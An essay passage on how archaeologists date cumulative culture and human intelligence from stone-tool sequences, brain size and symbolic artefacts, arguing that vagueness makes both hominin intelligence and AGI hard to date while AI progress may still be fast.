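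The list now has 33 units. For *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, Paige and Perreault (2023) built a larger sample by going through published descriptions of stone tools and marking each unit as present or absent. They used a codebook that defined what evidence was enough for each unit, so that others could repeat the work.

A basic Oldowan flake scores three. The knapper uses a hard hammer, supports the core by hand and rotates it between blows. A method from Nyabusosi in Uganda, about 1.8 million years old, scores seven. It has the same three steps plus four more:

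- shaping one face of the core with flakes struck inwards from around its edge;
- preparing the platform with small removals;
- keeping the face curved by taking flakes along its sides;
- removing flakes that travel past the middle of the piece.

The longest sequence, from a site in Finland about 10,000 years old, has 19 units. The knappers struck blades from one main platform and used several others to maintain the core. They probably switched between hard hammers, soft hammers, punches and steady pressure, and they trimmed some blades afterwards.

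The count includes each unit only once, however often the knapper repeats it, and doesn't reflect the order of the steps. Lomekwi's simplest method, with a hammer and an anvil, scores two, the same as a chimpanzee cracking a nut. The list of units also covers little besides the stone. It includes the use of asphalt but has no unit for carving a handle, so a hafted spear may score hardly more than its point alone.

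### What one individual could invent

Paige and Perreault wanted the count to date the start of cumulative culture, the accumulation of knowledge through social learning until it exceeds what one person could invent alone. Tools that require no more units than an ape or an untrained person can manage are not evidence of accumulated knowledge, but tools that require far more probably are.

The baseline comes from the technologies of living primates and from knapping experiments. In Paige's thesis, which used an earlier version of the data, the most demanding primate tool is a brush-tipped stick that chimpanzees in the Congo use to fish for termites. Making and maintaining it takes six steps, such as fraying the end and trimming the length. In an experiment by Moore and Perston, knappers struck flakes competently but chose each striking point at random, with no shape in mind. The longest sequence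 came to five units. Some of the results still looked like handaxes or prepared cores, so a handaxe-like shape does not prove that the maker planned a handaxe.

The dataset contains 62 toolmaking sequences. Tools from before 1.8 million years ago took two to four steps to make (Scientific American, *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*). Those made between 1.8 million and 600,000 years ago took four to seven steps, and later tools took five to 18, compared with a baseline of one to six (Arizona State University, *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution*, 2024). Scientific American and the thesis put the longest sequence at 19 steps. From these figures, Paige and Perreault (2024) conclude in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began* that hominins relied on cumulative culture by at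 least about 600,000 years ago.

That date depends on where one draws the line. In the thesis, Paige had concluded that hominins passed the baselines by about 1.8 million years ago, largely because seven units at Nyabusosi is more than the termite stick's six. The 2024 paper's date is for when tools became *significantly* more complex than the baseline, which takes much more than one extra unit. The two dates are more than a million years apart, though they rest on much the same evidence.

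The baseline of six steps may be too high. Paige added up every step observed in the chimpanzee group, without knowing whether any single stick went through them all. Chimpanzees also take years to master the tool, and few master the whole procedure, so they may depend on some accumulated knowledge of their own. A lower baseline would push the earliest date for cumulative culture further back.

Experiments give mixed evidence on whether people need to learn toolmaking from others. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie found that people with no training can come up with early knapping techniques, so these techniques do not require cultural transmission. But Morgan and colleagues, whose work Paige discusses, found that modern people struggle to make even simple flakes efficiently without somebody to learn from, and do better the more teaching they get. Both findings can be true, because a skill that people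 can invent alone can still be much easier to learn from others.

### How firm is the late rise?

Only 12 of the 56 sequences in the thesis are older than about 770,000 years, though they cover three-quarters of the period studied. The longest sequence in a larger sample will usually be longer, even if the toolmakers were no different, so the median length is a better guide. It doubled from five units before about 770,000 years ago to ten between then and the end of the last ice age.

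Paige also looked for a moment when growth in the longest sequence sped up. On the raw counts, there is a 90 per cent probability that this happened between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he thinned out the recent sites until they were as sparse as the old ones, and allowed for errors in dating and counting, the range widened to between 3.39 million years ago and the present, although the last million years remained the most likely period. The model assumed a single change of pace, so it couldn't show whether growth sped up suddenly or over several hundred thousand years.

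Paige also measured technology by counting how many of 21 kinds of tool and core appeared in each of 1,195 assemblages. By about 1.8 million years ago, variety had exceeded what random flaking can produce. The highest count, even including assemblages from the last 12,000 years, was 17 kinds, at Twin Rivers in Zambia about 200,000 years ago. Paige could not rule out that variety had increased at a fairly steady rate throughout. The history of complexity in stone technology therefore depends on how it is measured, and only the count of steps gives much support to a late acceleration.

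The data also depend on what archaeologists choose to publish. Paige and Perreault point out that reports on Acheulean sites often describe the handaxes and neglect the plain pebble cores. Their dataset has nothing from South America or West Africa. It also doesn't record how many tools each site yielded, which matters because a rare toolmaking step is more likely to turn up in a large collection.

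The biggest gap in the archaeological record is technology that was not made of stone. Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution, told Scientific American that wooden structures, ropes or nets may have involved cumulative culture before 600,000 years ago and left no trace. The oldest known wooden spears come from waterlogged ground in northern Europe, where there was too little oxygen for wood to decay. Wood rots in many other environments, so the lack of older spears is weak evidence of when hominins first made them.

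Other researchers use different evidence to date cumulative culture. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* puts its earliest signs in the same broad period as the first hafted tools. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank*, a study of the site of Jaljulia in Israel, describes handaxes from which knappers had also struck a planned flake. It treats this combination of two methods as a sign of cumulative culture by the end of the Acheulean. Both papers are compatible with a date of 600,000 years ago. Some researchers infer from differences among tools at Gona in Ethiopia, which are about 2.6 million years old, that toolmakers there were already copying local methods.

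Part of the disagreement is about how to define the term. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* quotes one definition that requires innovations to build into more complex repertoires, and another that requires behaviour no single human could invent. Paige mentions an even looser definition that counts any improvement spread by social learning, including one that makes a task simpler. That definition would include some animals that refine their migration routes over generations.

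### The grammar of toolmaking

In *The measurement, evolution, and neural representation of action grammars of human behavior*, Stout, Chaminade and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how toolmaking steps fit together, which counting units leaves out. They recorded 17 modern replications of two technologies, Oldowan flakes from about 2.5 million years ago and late Acheulean handaxes from about 500,000 years ago. They coded each session as a string of actions drawn from seven elementary types, such as striking the core or changing one's grip on it. Both technologies used the same seven types, so any difference between them had to lie in how the actions were arranged.

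One of their methods was a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that represents a sequence of visible actions using a smaller number of unseen states, each of which makes certain actions likely. More varied sequences need more states. The best model had four states for the Oldowan and six for the Acheulean. Oldowan toolmaking is in that sense a subset of Acheulean toolmaking, since the Acheulean model also described the Oldowan sequences well, but the Oldowan model described the Acheulean ones poorly.

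A separate method gave the same result. It used a program that finds recurring pairs of actions, replaces each pair with a rule, and then finds recurring pairs among the rules, much as a grammar builds phrases from words and sentences from phrases. The program found several rules that occurred only in the Acheulean strings and none that occurred only in the Oldowan ones.

Nearly all of the difference came from platform preparation. When the researchers removed its long runs of light taps, the two technologies no longer differed in how far the rules could compress them. The oldest known handaxes with prepared platforms date to only about 500,000 years ago, so the study provides little evidence about the first handaxes, which were made more than a million years earlier. On this measure, those first handaxes may have been closer to Oldowan tools than to the handaxes in the experiment.

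Some researchers hope that such grammars will connect toolmaking with the origin of language. Mahaney (2014) set a demanding test for that idea, requiring that a grammar with nested phrases fit handaxe making better than a simpler one that only specifies which action follows which. Stout and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that toolmaking requires a nested grammar, because such a grammar can also describe simple strings. The strings they analyzed also came from modern people, who already had language.

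### How hard each method is

Long toolmaking sequences are not necessarily hard to perform. For *Stone toolmaking difficulty and the evolution of hominin technological skills*, Muller, Shipton and Clarkson (2022) filmed one expert knapper making tools by four methods in which he was equally practised. A simple method produces discoids, which are cores worked from both sides around the rim. Prismatic blades are long, narrow flakes struck one after another from the same core.

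| Method | Median time per strike (seconds) | Median platform area (mm²) | Median flake, as share of all flakes from the core by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discoid | 0.60 | 160 | 0.67% |
| Handaxe | 0.60 | 38 | 0.39% |
| Levallois | 0.53 | 80 | 0.24% |
| Prismatic blade | 0.77 | 39 | 0.36% |

More time suggests more care, a smaller platform means the blow had to be more precise, and smaller flakes mean a more intricate sequence. Discoids were the easiest overall and prismatic blades the most demanding. The order of the methods in between depends on the measure. Levallois had the most intricate sequence but the quickest blows, and its strikes could be less accurate than those for the much older handaxe. Because later methods were not harder in every respect, it would be misleading to describe the change as a steady rise in "skill".

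The experiment used only one knapper, who had modern hands and a modern brain. It can rank the methods for him, but the ranking might have been different for *Homo erectus*, which had different hands.

### Tools and brains compared

The table compares the tool record with the phases Gingerich found in hominin brain size. The last column, from Paige's thesis, gives the longest sequence known by the end of each period.

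| Period | Brain size | Longest sequence so far (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2–2.0 Ma | nearly stationary | 4 |
| 2.0–1.5 Ma | rising | 7 |
| 1.5–0.7 Ma | stationary | 7 |
| 0.7 Ma to the start of farming | rising | 15 |
| Since the start of farming | level or falling | 19 |

Brain size and the length of toolmaking sequences appear to rise together until the last row of the table, but five broad periods with uncertain boundaries are only a weak test of the pattern. The match is also worse in detail. Hominins with brains little bigger than a chimpanzee's made flakes for most of a million years before the first rise in brain size that Gingerich identifies. If Du and colleagues are right, against Gingerich, that brains grew between 1.1 and 0.8 million years ago, then the longest known sequence stayed at seven units while they grew.

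Neanderthals had larger brains than we do today, yet their toolmaking sequences have nine to 13 units, with a median of 10.5, compared with seven to 15 and a median of 10 for *Homo sapiens* before farming. The comparison includes only six Neanderthal sequences and 11 of ours, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

Technology depended on more than brains. Key notes that preparing the platform of a late handaxe puts more force on the hand than earlier ways of handling a core, and may have required hands much like ours. Long childhoods leave more time for learning, and contact between groups introduces methods a group hasn't developed itself. Even a correlation between tool complexity and brain size wouldn't show that larger brains came first. Key describes a loop in which better tools brought more food, which favoured individuals whose bodies and minds suited toolmaking, and these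 individuals then relied on tools still more.

The last row of the table is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that brain size and tool complexity rose together. Some of the longest toolmaking sequences come from farming villages in the Levant and from Hawaii, where a privileged class of specialists made adzes. The people in these communities had brains no larger than those of the hunters who came before them. Paige suggests that apprenticeship and craft specialisation helped such communities keep unusually complex methods alive.

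## Why no single moment of becoming intelligent can be dated

Brains and tools did not change together, so neither gives an obvious point at which hominins became intelligent. Researchers have proposed several such points, but each came into doubt when someone found a fossil, an animal or a gene that did not fit.

### Brain volume and toolmaking as dividing lines

In 1948, the anatomist Arthur Keith set the minimum brain volume for a human at 750 cm³. He chose a figure about halfway between the largest gorilla brain he knew of, some 650 cm³, and the smallest in a sample of modern human skulls, 855 cm³. Any figure between those two would have separated living apes from living people equally well, and nothing in particular happened in evolution at 750 cm³.

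The minimum brain size for *Homo* had stood for sixteen years when Louis Leakey, Phillip Tobias and John Napier lowered it to 600 cm³ in 1964. They were naming *Homo habilis* from fossils at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania, and they estimated its brain at about 680 cm³. They had other reasons for putting the species in *Homo*, such as its hands and the stone tools nearby, so they were adjusting the minimum to fit the classification. Even 600 cm³ is awkward now, because one Kenyan skull that many specialists assign to *Homo habilis* had a brain volume of about 510 cm³. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* also fall below the minimum, if they belong in the genus at all.

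Toolmaking looked like a better criterion because it is something a mind does, but evidence from other animals has weakened it. In 1960, Jane Goodall watched chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania strip leaves from twigs and use the twigs to fish for termites. Leakey, who had sent her there, replied that scientists would now have to redefine tools, redefine man or accept chimpanzees as human. Tattersall notes that New Caledonian crows make stick tools too, and that some captive apes have become much better at knapping stone after intensive coaching.

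Humans clearly build on earlier inventions far more than chimpanzees do. According to *The origins of human cumulative culture*, chimpanzees have cultural traditions and sometimes teach, but there is no evidence that they build on earlier inventions beyond tools with three parts. Paige and Perreault's tool counts suggest dates for when humans began doing so that are more than a million years apart.

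### The human revolution and the search for a mutation

The best-known candidate for the moment is much later, usually dated to 50,000 to 40,000 years ago. It comes from the disputed idea of behavioural modernity, which holds that a recognisable package of art, symbols and advanced tools marks fully human thinking. John Shea, an archaeologist who wants to abandon the idea, traces its history in *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins* (American Scientist, 2011). By the 1920s, prehistorians had divided the European Old Stone Age into Lower, Middle and Upper phases. Upper sites contain carved bone tools, ornaments, art, signs of long-distance trade and ritual burials, while earlier sites have a narrow range of fairly simple stone tools. From the 1970s, archaeologists called this change a revolution, and a conference in Cambridge in the late 1980s extended the idea from Europe to the whole species.

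The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that a mutation about 50,000 years ago changed how the brain worked without changing the skull. People with more or less modern skeletons had already existed for over 100,000 years by then, so such a mutation would explain why modern behaviour came so long after modern anatomy. But no fossil can test the proposal, because the mutation would have left no trace in the skull.

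DNA can partly test whether a genetic change caused the revolution. One early candidate was FOXP2, a gene that causes severe speech problems when one copy is damaged. The human version of its protein differs from the chimpanzee version in two places. Shea recounts that Klein and others attributed the revolution to this gene until geneticists found the human version in Neanderthals, whose line separated from ours at least about 400,000 years ago. The simplest explanation is that both lines inherited the variant from a common ancestor, which would make it several hundred thousand years too old to have caused the revolution. Interbreeding could also have carried it from one line to the other.

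Klein's hypothesis doesn't depend on FOXP2, because another mutation could have had the same effect. But a single mutation that spread quickly to everyone should have left a stretch of unusually uniform DNA around it in all living people. Geneticists have looked for such a sweep just before 50,000 years ago and haven't found one. Klein has also suggested that the cause could have been a new combination of genes, which would leave a fainter trace.

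Geography makes the hypothesis even harder to defend. Tattersall (2009), in *Becoming Modern Homo sapiens*, thinks that people may have reached Australia by about 60,000 years ago. If so, a mutation that arose in Africa 10,000 years later would have had to spread to people already living in Australia. Tattersall also objects that Klein's scenario requires people with new brains to have replaced people with identical skeletons across the whole Old World in very little time.

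### The African evidence

In their 2000 paper "The revolution that wasn't", Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks rejected the idea of a sudden revolution. They argued that archaeologists had generalized from Europe, where *Homo sapiens* arrived late. Immigrants bring everything they know with them, so their arrival looks like a revolution even if their ancestors took 200,000 years to learn it.

McBrearty and Brooks looked for signs of abstract thinking, planning, innovation and symbolic behaviour in the African Middle Stone Age, the period in which our species appeared. They found many of the behaviours thought to have begun in Europe, some 250,000 years old or more. They concluded that Africans had developed modern behaviour piece by piece, starting around the origin of *Homo sapiens*, and that no late mutation was necessary.

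Later finds have made it even harder to defend the idea that a package appeared 50,000 years ago. The dates below come from *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2025), except for the engraved ochre (a reddish mineral pigment), which Tattersall describes.

| Sign | Oldest evidence | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Stone tools fitted to handles | perhaps 500 ka, at least 280 ka | Africa |
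| Wooden structure with joints | 476 ka | Zambia |
| Use of ochre by *Homo sapiens* or direct ancestors | 295 ka | Kenya |
| Pierced shell beads | 142 ka | North Africa |
| Ochre engraved with geometric designs | 77 ka | South Africa |
| Paintings of animals | 45.5 ka | Indonesia |
| Carved ivory figures | 35 ka | Germany |

These dates span more than 400,000 years. A table of first appearances leaves out losses, so the dates would seem to support the steady accumulation that McBrearty and Brooks described even if some inventions had disappeared for long periods. If people invented beads, forgot them for 20,000 years and invented them again, the table would show one invention and no loss.

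Scerri and Will (2023), in *The revolution that still isn't*, reviewed the African evidence region by region. Like McBrearty and Brooks, they found no threshold at which a complete modern package appears, but they also found no smooth accumulation across the continent. Innovations appeared at different times in different regions and lasted for different lengths of time, and for long periods little changed or built on what came before. They consider the idea of a modern package obsolete.

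*Experimentation preceding innovation in a MIS5 Pre-Still Bay layer*, a 2021 study of Diepkloof Rock Shelter, describes new techniques and symbolic behaviours that arose independently in various parts of southern Africa, well before the Still Bay and Howiesons Poort, the two toolmaking traditions in which they are most fully developed. Elsewhere, modern-looking behaviour appears at a few sites, or for a few thousand years, and then vanishes. Shea argues that a landmark in human evolution should not disappear for long periods after people reach it.

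Shea also tried a direct test, recording which of five basic ways of working a stone core were present at sites in eastern Africa between 284,000 and 6,000 years old. He found wide variety throughout, with neither a steady build-up nor a revolution. The test is crude, as he admits, because a method counts as present whether the knapper takes five steps or fifteen. Counts of the steps themselves do rise late. So his result is good evidence that early *Homo sapiens* were versatile, but much weaker evidence that their technology was as complex as later people's.

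Scerri and Will think population size and contact between populations explain much of the pattern. A small group can lose a craft by bad luck. Suppose each skilled maker has a one-in-three chance of dying without a trained successor, independently of the others, and those who do leave successors always train enough people to restore the number. A group with three makers will lose the craft in about one generation in 27, or roughly every 700 years. A group with ten will lose it in about one generation in 59,000. Groups in contact can also relearn what one of them has forgotten. Researchers still argue about how much of the archaeological record this mechanism explains, but it shows how skills could come and go while brains stayed the same.

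Scerri and Will go further and read the patchy record as a sign that people everywhere had similar mental abilities. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's summary of an interview with them, *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri & Manuel Will* (2024), those abilities have probably existed for the last few hundred thousand years. The record fits that view, but it also fits modest changes in ability that population effects have hidden.

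### Tattersall's case for a late start

Tattersall also thinks that anatomy and behaviour changed at different times, but he draws a very different conclusion. In his view, symbolic thought differs in kind from what apes have, not just in degree. It involves breaking the world into mental symbols and recombining them to ask what might happen or might have happened, and he believes that only our species does this.

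Tattersall's argument starts from the gap between the first roughly modern skulls and the first symbolic objects. The oldest skulls he accepts as roughly modern come from Ethiopia and are about 195,000 and 160,000 years old. The stone tools found with them are unimpressive, and those with the younger skull include some of the last African handaxes. Around 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* in the Levant were still making the same tools as Neanderthals. The first objects he confidently accepts as symbolic are under 100,000 years old, mainly engraved ochre and pierced shells from Blombos Cave in South Africa and similar shells from Morocco.

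He explains the gap by exaptation, the use of an existing structure for a new purpose. The ancestors of birds had feathers for millions of years before they flew. Likewise, the developmental change that produced the modern skeleton may also have produced a brain capable of using symbols, but nobody used it that way until somebody invented language. He cites deaf schoolchildren in Nicaragua, who recently created their own sign language, as evidence that people without a language can make one. His explanation is more plausible than Klein's because an invention can spread between existing groups without one population replacing another.

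The African dates have changed since Tattersall wrote. Beads at least 142,000 years old rule out "under 100,000" and shorten the gap. But the oldest known remains of *Homo sapiens* are now about 300,000 years old, which lengthens it again unless one uses a stricter definition of the species. Ochre could close the gap almost entirely if people in Kenya were painting their bodies with it 295,000 years ago. But it also works as sunscreen, insect repellent and an ingredient of glue, so its presence doesn't settle how they used it.

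Neanderthals are a more serious problem for him, because he ties the capacity for symbols to the skeleton of *Homo sapiens*. If Neanderthals used symbols, the capacity either evolved twice or was already present in a common ancestor with a different skeleton. Neanderthals were processing ochre 250,000 to 200,000 years ago, and researchers have also credited them with ornaments and burials. Dots and hand stencils in Spanish caves may be more than 64,800 years old, which would make Neanderthals the likely artists, though critics dispute the dates. A carved shell from Java, found in deposits associated with *Homo erectus*, is about 500,000 years old, but it is an isolated find.

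Tattersall doubts that people at Pinnacle Point in South Africa were using pigment symbolically about 160,000 years ago, partly because the "almost certainly nonsymbolic" Neanderthals used it too. This argument assumes that Neanderthals did not think symbolically, which is the point in dispute, so no discovery of Neanderthal pigment could count as evidence against it.

Tattersall's independent argument is that Neanderthals in Europe left only a few possible symbols, while the people who replaced them left abundant art and ornament. The contrast is real, but it compares Neanderthals with *Homo sapiens* after about 40,000 years ago. Tattersall sees no evidence that the two species behaved or thought differently in the Levant 60,000 years earlier. In 2008 he also saw little credible evidence that they had interbred, but geneticists have since found Neanderthal DNA in living people. Despite the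 supposed difference in thinking, then, some members of the two species had children together, and those children left descendants.

Much of the case for abruptness is conceptual. Tattersall calls the move from a mind without symbols to one with them virtually unimaginable, but our failure to imagine a halfway stage is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Even if he is right, his theory doesn't give a single date, because it involves a change in the brain around 200,000 years ago and an invention at some unknown later time. A forecaster would have to decide which of the two counts as becoming intelligent.

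### What living foragers would leave behind

All sides in this dispute have to infer what minds were like from objects. To test how well that works, Stibbard-Hawkes asked what traces archaeologists would find of three groups of African hunter-gatherers whose minds are certainly modern. He used inventories of 256 kinds of artefact made by the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo and the G//ana of Botswana. For each kind, he recorded whether it was symbolic, using a generous definition that included toys, musical instruments and decorated tools, and whether any of its materials would normally survive in the ground.

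The analysis excluded items with traded materials such as metal and glass, which nobody had in the Stone Age. The estimated chance that a symbolic artefact contained something durable was then 6 per cent for the Mbuti, 13 per cent for the Hadza and 34 per cent for the G//ana. Only seven kinds of durable symbolic artefact remained across all three groups, and most were ostrich-eggshell beads. The Mbuti had one, a ritual horn that they more often make from wood. An archaeologist using some published criteria would probably conclude that the Mbuti lacked modern cognition.

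This is strong evidence against inferring a limited mind from a single site without symbols, but weaker evidence against inferring one from a whole continent without them. The inventories list the kinds of artefact people made but not how many of each, and a single kind, such as an eggshell bead, can leave thousands of objects. Two of the three groups made durable beads. If dozens of separate populations had made ornaments for 150,000 years, some of them would probably have used shell or bone, and archaeologists might have found some of those ornaments. Stibbard-Hawkes acknowledges that his data don't explain why durable symbols eventually became common.

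Durability can also distort the order in which inventions seem to appear. Clothing in the three groups had only a 1 or 2 per cent chance of containing a durable part, compared with 17 to 41 per cent for tools used to make other things. Even if hominins had invented both at the same time, archaeologists would expect the oldest surviving tools to be older than the oldest surviving clothing. Among the G//ana, though, symbolic items such as ritual objects and ornaments were more likely to last than manufacturing tools, because of the eggshell in them.

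### Problems that better evidence would solve

Suppose that somebody had filmed every hominin life of the last seven million years. Several of the obstacles to a date would disappear.

The oldest known art, like the oldest known stone tools, gives only a minimum age. The paintings in the table come from Sulawesi, and in 2024 researchers dated another picture there to at least 51,200 years ago, making it more than 5,000 years older. The film would show the first painting, even if it was on bark or skin. It would also show whether people put ochre on their faces or in their glue, and record what they said to one another. Even without a film, new sites and better dating methods can reduce these gaps in the evidence a little.

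Abilities that nobody used are harder to date. People first read and wrote a little over 5,000 years ago, but children from societies without writing learn to read when they go to school. The capacity to read must therefore be older than writing, even though nobody read anything during the previous 100,000 years. Somebody would have to raise a child born 200,000 years ago in today's world to find out whether that child could have learned. Even a complete record of what hominins did would not show everything they could have done, and on Tattersall's theory the gap between the two lasted about 100,000 years.

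### Problems that would remain

Intelligence includes planning, remembering, learning from others, using language and reasoning about things that aren't there. Archaeologists take traps and snares as signs of working memory, sea crossings as signs of planning, and art as a sign of language, so they get different dates depending on which ability they look for. Even a complete record of human evolution would show a separate history for each ability, and we would still have to decide which ones count as intelligence and how many a hominin needed.

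Settling on one ability would not be enough either, because "intelligent" is vague. Imagine a line of about 260,000 women that starts with somebody alive today, followed by her mother, her grandmother and so on back to the split from chimpanzees. The first woman can learn algebra, and the last could not. To say where intelligence began, someone would have to pick out an intelligent daughter whose mother was not intelligent, though the two differed no more than mothers and daughters usually do. The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can discover. Many others think there is no such boundary. Either way, a complete record of these women's lives would not settle the question, just as people can agree on everything an AI system does and still dispute whether it is AGI.

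Researchers can avoid vagueness by choosing an exact threshold, as Keith did, but a threshold for individuals still doesn't give a date for a species. If average brain volume grew at the long-run rate, it took about 550,000 years to rise from 675 to 825 cm³. If brain volume also varied as much in earlier populations as it does among modern people, at least one adult in eight would have been on the opposite side of Keith's threshold from the majority throughout that time. Parents above the threshold would often have had children below it.

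### A change without a date can still be sudden

The change could still have been fast. A population can pass quickly from one state to another without crossing a sharp boundary, just as water in a kettle goes from cold to hot.

Missing evidence also doesn't show whether the change was fast or slow. If a group in Africa invented language 200,000 years ago and it spread across the continent in 5,000 years, the change would be abrupt by evolutionary standards, but nobody could date it from the objects we have. The abilities that make up intelligence could each have arrived quickly at different times, or most of them could have existed for ages with little effect until one more made them useful together. Scerri and Will reject the idea of a revolution, but they think connected African populations took many millennia to reach the critical mass at which culture began to build on itself. Change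 can be fast once a critical mass is reached, even if reaching it was slow.

Human behaviour certainly changed, since people 40,000 years ago were painting caves and carving ivory and, as far as anyone knows, people 300,000 years ago were not. *The Fate of Behavioral Modernity* (Meneganzin, 2025) argues against archaeologists who want to drop the concept of behavioural modernity, because a transition of some kind still needs investigation even if the traits once used to define it no longer form a single package. Showing that this transition was gradual would require measuring its rate, as palaeontologists have done for brain volume, but nobody has a comparable series of measurements for language or symbolic thought.

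## The argument that machine intelligence will also arrive gradually

If nobody can say when hominins became intelligent, perhaps nobody will be able to say when machines did. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. No moment marks the point at which hominins became intelligent.
2. AI resembles hominins in whatever respect explains this.
3. So no moment will mark the arrival of AGI.
4. So progress towards AGI will be gradual.

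These steps are partly a reconstruction, because few people spell them out. The Scientific American article on our evolutionary past comes close to doing so, but it argues mainly from the origin of many-celled life. *AGI, the new intelligent species*, a post by the founder of the AI company Sherpa.ai, likens the opposing view, that AGI will arrive suddenly, to abiogenesis, the origin of life from inert matter. The founder expects AGI to come gradually, but his reason is that language models already have some generality.

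### Other reasons to doubt an AGI moment

Some people argue, without appealing to evolution, that AGI will not arrive at a single moment. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a 2025 essay in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that AGI would not be a discontinuity in the properties of AI systems or in their effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would have no implications for businesses, policymakers or safety. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), with which both are affiliated, their reason is that AI spreads slowly through society, and they think this spread matters more than breakthroughs.

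In the essay, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can recognise AGI only in retrospect. AGI matters because of its expected effects, but people have to define it by the properties of the system. The effects depend heavily on the design of the environment in which the system works, so nobody can know on the day of its release whether it will be transformative. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose goal was easy to observe.

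Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't need a premise about hominins, and it is hard to combine with the argument from evolution. Their case depends largely on AI's effects building up slowly, but the effects of human intelligence look like the least gradual part of human history, since farming, cities and writing all came so late. If hominins are a good guide to AI, they count against a slow build-up of effects. If they are a poor guide, the argument from evolution fails, though the essay may still be right.

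### A blurred boundary

The claim that no single moment marked the arrival of intelligence in hominins applies fairly well to AGI. We can't say when hominins became intelligent, partly because evidence has been lost, but even a complete record would not give a date, because "intelligent" is vague. AI's record is much closer to complete, since laboratories announce models on known days and anyone can look up the test scores. But "AGI" is no more precise than "intelligent", so a fuller record still doesn't settle what would count as its arrival.

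The vagueness of "AGI" makes its arrival date unclear only if some machines are borderline cases. A hominin mother and daughter differed so little that any line between them would be arbitrary, but two successive AI models can differ a great deal. If a laboratory went straight from a pocket calculator to a machine that could do every job in the laboratory, everybody would agree on when AGI arrived, even though the term would still be vague.

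GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026, seems to be a borderline case of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as predicting that people would look back and date the creation of AGI to "about this time". Days earlier, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

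Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then declared that AGI had arrived. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that such declarations confuse the debate and that Astra does not meet the conventional definitions.

Huang had made the same claim before Astra existed. In *PONTIFEX*, pontifexaaman recounts a podcast in which the host, Lex Fridman, defined AGI as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth over a billion dollars. Huang said AGI had been achieved, then added that many people use such a product for a couple of months before it "kind of dies away". Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher, was dismissive of a similar test in which a machine goes online and makes a million dollars. She told Scienceline (2026) that none of the proposed tests for AGI was satisfactory.

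OpenAI's charter has a stricter definition: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that standard, Brockman's claim looks premature. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of whether a model can carry out a business process with several steps. Later in the year, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Astra's successor and five other models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. One organisation's work is a small sample of the economy, but a machine that outperformed people at most economically valuable work should probably have passed.

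So Astra may count as AGI under a loose definition but not under the charter's, much as *Homo habilis* was human by Leakey's minimum brain volume but not by Keith's. Newer models have not ended the argument. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning that its abilities are very uneven, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the same blogger writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. Scientific American notes that human abilities are uneven too.

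Some of this dispute may be about publicity, since a company gains from being first to AGI whether or not the word means much. A contract is better evidence that the term is vague, because the parties have a reason to be precise. According to natlikethat's *Why there is no AGI*, OpenAI's 2019 agreement with Microsoft let OpenAI's board declare AGI achieved and withdraw Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property. In April 2026, the two companies replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032. Altman had anticipated the difficulty in a 2024 interview. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time and expects people to disagree even about the year it arrives.

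### Biological time and engineering time

Progress can be fast even when the boundary it crosses is blurred. Hominins are a poor guide to the speed of AI because they evolved over biological generations, and their brains took about 111,000 of these to triple in volume. By comparison, Epoch AI lists only 23 models that set a record for their type between March 2023 and June 2026 on its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Thirteen were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and ten were not. Eighteen of the 23 beat every earlier model of either type.

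A new model is not equivalent to a new generation, because training one model involves a vast number of small adjustments and engineers may also redesign the system between models. Still, the comparison shows that the biological rate has little to do with AI. If each record-holder had improved on the last by the percentage that hominin brains grew per generation, all 23 together would have gained about 0.02 per cent.

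Hominin brains evolved slowly for reasons specific to animals. Hominins took many years to grow old enough to have children. Selection could act only on inherited differences, and according to Du and colleagues it favoured larger brains only some of the time. Engineers don't have to wait for a model to grow up, and they can make the next one many times larger or use a method from one system in another. AI may run into limits of its own, such as shortages of chips, electricity or data, but a forecaster would learn about those by studying these resources rather than fossils.

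AI can also speed up its own development, whereas better tools helped hominins get more food but did not shorten their pregnancies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times, as thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR found no clear bottleneck for the next twelve months. The estimate is subjective and covers one company, and Globaia notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. If the estimate is roughly right, AI may progress faster in future than its past pace suggests.

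### Steady on one measure, sudden on another

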